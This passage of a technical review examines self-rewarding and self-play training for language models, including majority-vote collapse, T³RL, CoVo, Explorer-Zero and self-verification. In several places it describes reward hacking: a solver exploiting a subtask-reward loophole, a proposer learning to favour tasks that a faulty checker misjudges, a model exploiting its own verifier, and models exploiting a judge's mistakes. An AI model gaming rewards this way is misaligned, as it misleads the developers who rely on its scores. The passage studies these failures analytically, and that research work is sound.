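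Even stable runs eventually ran short of new tasks. By then, only about one of the 128 tasks the proposer wrote at each step entered the pool. The loop estimates a task's difficulty from eight extra attempts, so finding that one task could take up to 1,024 responses, eight times as many as the solver trained on. In the run with true outputs, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly while the solver practised on old tasks, and stopped improving after about step 440.

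A looser gate would not have solved this. When Pu and colleagues raised the chance that an invalid task gets through (the leak) from 0 to 0.20, the share of tasks entering the pool stayed flat, rising only in runs where the solver had already collapsed. They conclude that the bottleneck was the requirement that tasks be suitably difficult.

Loosening the gate later in training didn't help either. The run that switched to a leak of 0.05 after 150 steps had an accuracy of 48% at step 500, compared with 69% under a strict gate. No leaky run beat the strict one. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside or planning task difficulty better.

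### Stopping early

If accuracy rises before it falls, developers can save checkpoints and keep the best one. They can identify the peak afterwards, but they need some checked answers to do so. For example, keeping the step 45 checkpoint of R-Zero's four-billion-parameter solver instead of the step 60 checkpoint would have avoided a 2.6-point drop in mathematics.

He and colleagues recommend using short diagnostic runs to decide when to stop training, but a stopping point from one setup may not suit another. In their experiments with majority voting, training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight. Larger models didn't last longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a three-billion-parameter OctoThinker model outlasted the eight-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps.

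Other settings did little to delay collapse. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed it by about 40 steps and made training more erratic. Sampling at a higher temperature kept training stable for longer but lowered peak accuracy. Training on a small set of questions worked better but limits what the model can practise on.

A model stopped early misses whatever it could have learned later from a better reward. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO experiment, the model trained on real answers kept improving after the one trained on votes had peaked.

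The best checkpoint also keeps the mistakes that training has already reinforced. Suppose that on a hard question, 20% of the model's answers agree on one wrong answer, 15% are right, and the rest are scattered. If training multiplies the wrong answer's odds by five, its share rises to 56% and the right answer's falls to about 8%. Average accuracy could still be at its peak, because accuracy on easier questions has risen by more than it has fallen on hard ones.

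### Letting a tool influence the vote

Liao and colleagues' method, T³RL, changes how much each rollout's vote counts. A separate language model turns each rollout's calculations into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the rollout's answer, the rollout gets extra votes. Otherwise, it keeps its single vote. Giving matching rollouts five votes worked best for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

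Suppose eight of 16 rollouts share a wrong answer, six are right and two give other answers. The wrong answer would win an ordinary vote. Now suppose each rollout that passes the check counts as five votes, and two of the eight wrong rollouts and three of the six right ones pass. The wrong answer gets 2 × 5 + 6 = 16 votes and the right one gets 3 × 5 + 3 = 18. The right answer becomes the pseudo-label, and all six right rollouts earn the reward, including the three that failed the check.

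Liao and colleagues compared T³RL with ordinary voting on five models and three mathematics benchmarks, training on the benchmark questions without their answers. T³RL did better in all 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% with T³RL and 15.8% with voting. The other gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.8 points. Several were no larger than the variation between runs, but a gain in every comparison is unlikely to be due to chance.

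The clearest result came from logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one, A says that B is a knave, and B says that the two of them are of different kinds, so A must be the knave. The verifier turned the model's solutions into logical constraints, which the program Z3 checked. Ordinary voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T³RL raised it to 78.5%.

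The verifier was much less reliable for mathematics. On rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 73.2% of its verdicts were right. But only 25% of the rollouts it approved were correct, and it approved just 51.5% of the correct ones. These figures imply that about 13% of the rollouts were correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been right about 87% of the time.

The verifier could still help, because it approved about 52% of correct rollouts and only 23% of wrong ones. If each approved rollout gets five votes, a correct rollout is worth about 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one about 1.9. The correct answer should therefore win on average if it has more than about 63% as many rollouts as the most common wrong answer. If that wrong answer had 40% of the rollouts, the correct answer would need about 25%. This assumes that the verifier is no more likely to approve common mistakes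 than unusual ones.

Counting only approved rollouts worked less well because the verifier rejects so many correct ones. A very weak verifier can make the labels less stable than ordinary voting does. Letting the same 1.5-billion-parameter verifier use Python, instead of judging rollouts by reading alone, raised the AIME score from 18.3% to 20.8%.

The false solution can still earn full reward under T³RL. If all 16 rollouts give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote even if every rollout fails the check. The experiments also used small benchmark sets for training, where ordinary voting is less likely to collapse. They show that tools can improve the labels, but not that T³RL would avoid collapse in a long run on thousands of questions.

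### Rewarding consistent or confident reasoning

CoVo, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, checks whether a response's reasoning leads to its own answer. It collects the different answers from a group of responses to one prompt. At each step of a response, it then measures the probability the model would assign to each of those answers if the reasoning stopped there.

Consistency is the share of steps at which the response's own final answer is the most probable. Volatility measures how late in the response a different answer is still the most probable. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, average consistency was 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones.

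CoVo could have penalised the response that calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0, as long as some other rollout answered 68.4. The calculation would probably have made 68.4 more probable than 0, which would have lowered the response's consistency. But once every rollout answers 0, there is no other answer to compare it with, so 0 is the most probable candidate at every step and consistency is 1.

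In the formula, volatility lowers the reward only when it differs between responses, although Zhang and colleagues intended high volatility to count against an answer. The formula treats each response as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, then averages the arrows of responses that share an answer. The reward is the length of the average arrow. If two responses with the same answer both have a consistency of 0.8, the reward is 0.8 whether both have a volatility of 0.1 or both have a volatility of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues also add a smaller curiosity reward for less predictable reasoning, which is meant to keep the responses varied.

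CoVo and majority voting reached nearly the same final accuracy. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% with CoVo, 67.8% with majority voting and 67.4% with GRPO on real answers, so CoVo's lead over voting was two problems out of 500. The better evidence for CoVo is that its reward accuracy stayed high during training with this model, while majority voting's was less stable. CoVo still depends on wrong reasoning switching between answers, which is least likely for mistakes that the model makes almost every time.

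SCOPE weights each vote by how confident the model was over the steps of its reasoning, and it divides the rollouts into subgroups that choose their own labels. A minority answer can therefore win if the model reached it with enough confidence, and different subgroups can reward different answers. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, SCOPE helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about as much as TTRL-Guard did. But weighting by confidence can also favour a wrong answer, and if all the rollouts agree, every subgroup chooses the same answer.

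| Reward | What earns it | If every rollout gives the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | The most common answer | Full reward |
| T³RL | The answer with the most votes after the tool check | Full reward |
| CoVo | Reasoning that favours its own answer over the others | Full reward, apart from the curiosity reward |
| SCOPE | The answer with the most confidence-weighted votes in a subgroup | Full reward |
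| Reliable outside check | An answer that passes the check | No reward |

### Checks outside the model

When the reward comes from running Python or a proof checker, 16 identical wrong answers get no reward. But these programs check only formal objects such as code and proofs. If the model writes a task in ordinary language, something also has to ensure that the wording matches what the program checks.

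*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn practical decisions into optimisation problems. As proposer, the model writes a description, a mathematical version of the problem and code to solve it. An established optimisation program, such as Gurobi, solves the mathematical version. As solver, the model sees only the description and earns most of its reward for reaching the same optimal value as the program.

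The solver can't earn that part of the reward through agreement alone, but the reference value depends on the proposer's mathematics. Suppose the description gives a factory 40 hours of machine time and the mathematical version gives it 50. Gurobi will correctly solve the 50-hour version, and a solver that reads the description properly will lose reward. The proposer's reward depends on whether its mathematics and code agree, but not on whether its description matches them. Jiang and colleagues also test new problems on the solver and use those of medium difficulty to guide later ones, which may filter out some mismatches.

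In SPICE, published in October 2025, the proposer reads a source document and writes a question with an answer based on it. The solver has to answer without seeing the document, and rollouts that agree on a different answer earn no reward. The method assumes that the document is right and that the proposer has understood it. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, SPICE beat R-Zero by two points.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same idea to tasks with many steps. Its test environments were a simulated household, a simulated science laboratory and AppWorld, a collection of simulated phone and web apps. The proposer explores the environment, decides on a task and carries it out. The system saves the final state and any intermediate states that the proposer marks as subtasks. It then resets the environment and gives the solver only the written task.

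The solver receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the saved final state. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of the saved subtasks it completed. The proposer has already carried out the task, so the saved state must be reachable, whereas an ordinary model-written task may be impossible to complete.

The table shows results for three versions. The first treats the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct, much like a majority vote.

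| Version | Household | Science | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task written without exploring, state chosen by vote | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Task carried out by the proposer | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| With rewards for subtasks | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

On the science tasks, the version that used votes ended below the untrained model's 7.0%. But that version's proposer also wrote its tasks without exploring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check. The full method came close to training on human-written tasks in AppWorld (59.7% compared with 62.7%), but was further behind in the other two environments.

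Subtask rewards leave a loophole because a subtask counts if the solver reaches the saved state at any point, even if it later undoes the work. A solver that completes every subtask but finishes in the wrong state earns 1, the same reward as a solver that succeeds. Liu and colleagues measured performance with the benchmarks' own tests, so this can't have inflated their reported scores. The method also needs an environment that developers can reset and whose state a program can read, which most real websites and organisations don't allow.

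### Can a model check its own answers?

Some answers are easier to check than to find. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 6 and 25 can reach 49 with 25 + 4 × 6. Finding this can take several attempts, but checking it takes one multiplication and one addition.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles. After a model proposed an expression, they prompted it again to judge whether the expression followed the rules and reached the target. The model replied true or false.

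The paper is ambiguous about which score trained the model. In one sentence, He and colleagues write that they used a ground-truth program to compute the reward, but elsewhere they describe the self-verification score as the proxy reward used in training. They also compare self-verification with a separate run trained on true scores, and the two runs would have been the same if the program had supplied both rewards. Reward accuracy, the agreement between the training reward and the true score, would also have stayed at 100%, but it fell around step 200. They must therefore have trained the model on its own verdicts and used the program to measure whether those verdicts were right.

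After the dip, reward accuracy recovered and stayed above 50%, and the true score kept rising. Both models did much better than they did with a confidence reward. He and colleagues interpret the dip as the model trying to exploit the verifier, and the recovery as evidence that it was learning to solve the puzzles.

The recovery in reward accuracy alone is weak evidence, because if a verifier approved everything, its reward accuracy would equal the share of correct answers and rise whenever the solver improved. The steady rise in the true score is more convincing. Such a verifier would give every rollout the same reward, leaving the solver nothing to learn from, so the verdicts must have continued to separate some right answers from wrong ones.

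The result depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with a detailed prompt that told it not to look for a new solution, but not with a shorter one. The instruction-tuned version learned with both prompts, improving from above 60% to above 80%.

This is an external reward in He and colleagues' classification, because it relies on checking being easier than solving. But the model still does the checking, so a consistently wrong model can earn full reward if it also marks its wrong answers correct. This is unlikely on Countdown, where the check is simple arithmetic. In Liao and colleagues' experiments on AIME, where checking is harder, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as its own verifier with Python raised its score only from 15.8% to 16.7%.

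### How accurate does a check have to be?

When a checker decides the reward, Youden's index is the average amount by which a right answer earns more than a wrong one. If the index is positive and the checker's errors are random, training still favours right answers, though more weakly. This fits Rad and colleagues' theorem, which puts the danger point for a fixed set of tasks at an index of zero.

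A check can therefore be quite poor and still useful. Liao and colleagues' mathematics verifier has an index of about 0.28, based on the approval rates of 52% and 23%. Pu and colleagues cite a finding by Plesner and colleagues that training with a checker that had up to 15% noise produced most of the gain of training with a clean one.

Majority voting makes systematic errors. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, voting marks every correct answer as incorrect and the most common wrong answer as correct, so the index for that question is negative. A good average across questions can hide these negative values.

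Pu and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that the tolerance is much lower when a model writes its own tasks. They argue that it is because accuracy had collapsed at a leak of 0.40, where the gate's index was still 0.6. But their solver was rewarded for agreement, so it had no noisy checker of its answers. The leak also differs from the share of invalid tasks in the pool. With a leak of 0.40 and no other filtering, invalid tasks would make up about 9% of the pool if the proposer wrote 20% invalid tasks, and about 62% if it wrote 80%. Neither figure is comparable to the error rate of a checker that misjudges 15% of answers.

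Self-play probably still tolerates fewer checker errors than training on a fixed set of questions. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects most correct answers to one unusual kind of task, so that the solver appears to succeed in one of eight attempts, compared with six of eight on ordinary tasks. A proposer rewarded with 1 minus the success rate earns 0.875 for the unusual task and 0.25 for an ordinary one, so it learns to write more of these unusual tasks. In a fixed set of questions, their share can't grow.

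A fair test would flip the same share of an accurate checker's verdicts both on a fixed set of tasks and in a self-play loop with a strict gate. It should include errors that depend on the kind of task, since a proposer can learn to find those but not random ones.

### Subjects without a cheap check

For many tasks, no program can decide whether an answer is good. Yang and colleagues give creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents as examples. Such tasks can have several good outcomes, and the quality of an outcome may depend on personal preferences or on consequences that appear much later.

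Existing text can provide some of the missing information. He et al. describe methods that reward a model for correctly predicting the next part of a document. The answer comes from the document, so the model can't change it by agreeing with itself. But predicting what an author wrote is different from judging whether it was true or worth writing.

DuPO rewards a model when it can reconstruct its original input from its own output. A summary or translation that lost important information would make reconstruction harder. But the image networks that Chu and colleagues studied passed a similar test by hiding details of the input in a map, so successful reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the output is useful to a person.

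The usual alternative is a learned judge, such as a reward model, a language model with written criteria, or the guide in Self-Guided Self-Play. Yang and colleagues stress that these scores are still proxies, and a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. People can audit a sample of the judgements, but this becomes expensive as responses get longer. On tasks near the limit of human expertise, auditors may need a model's help to find the errors.
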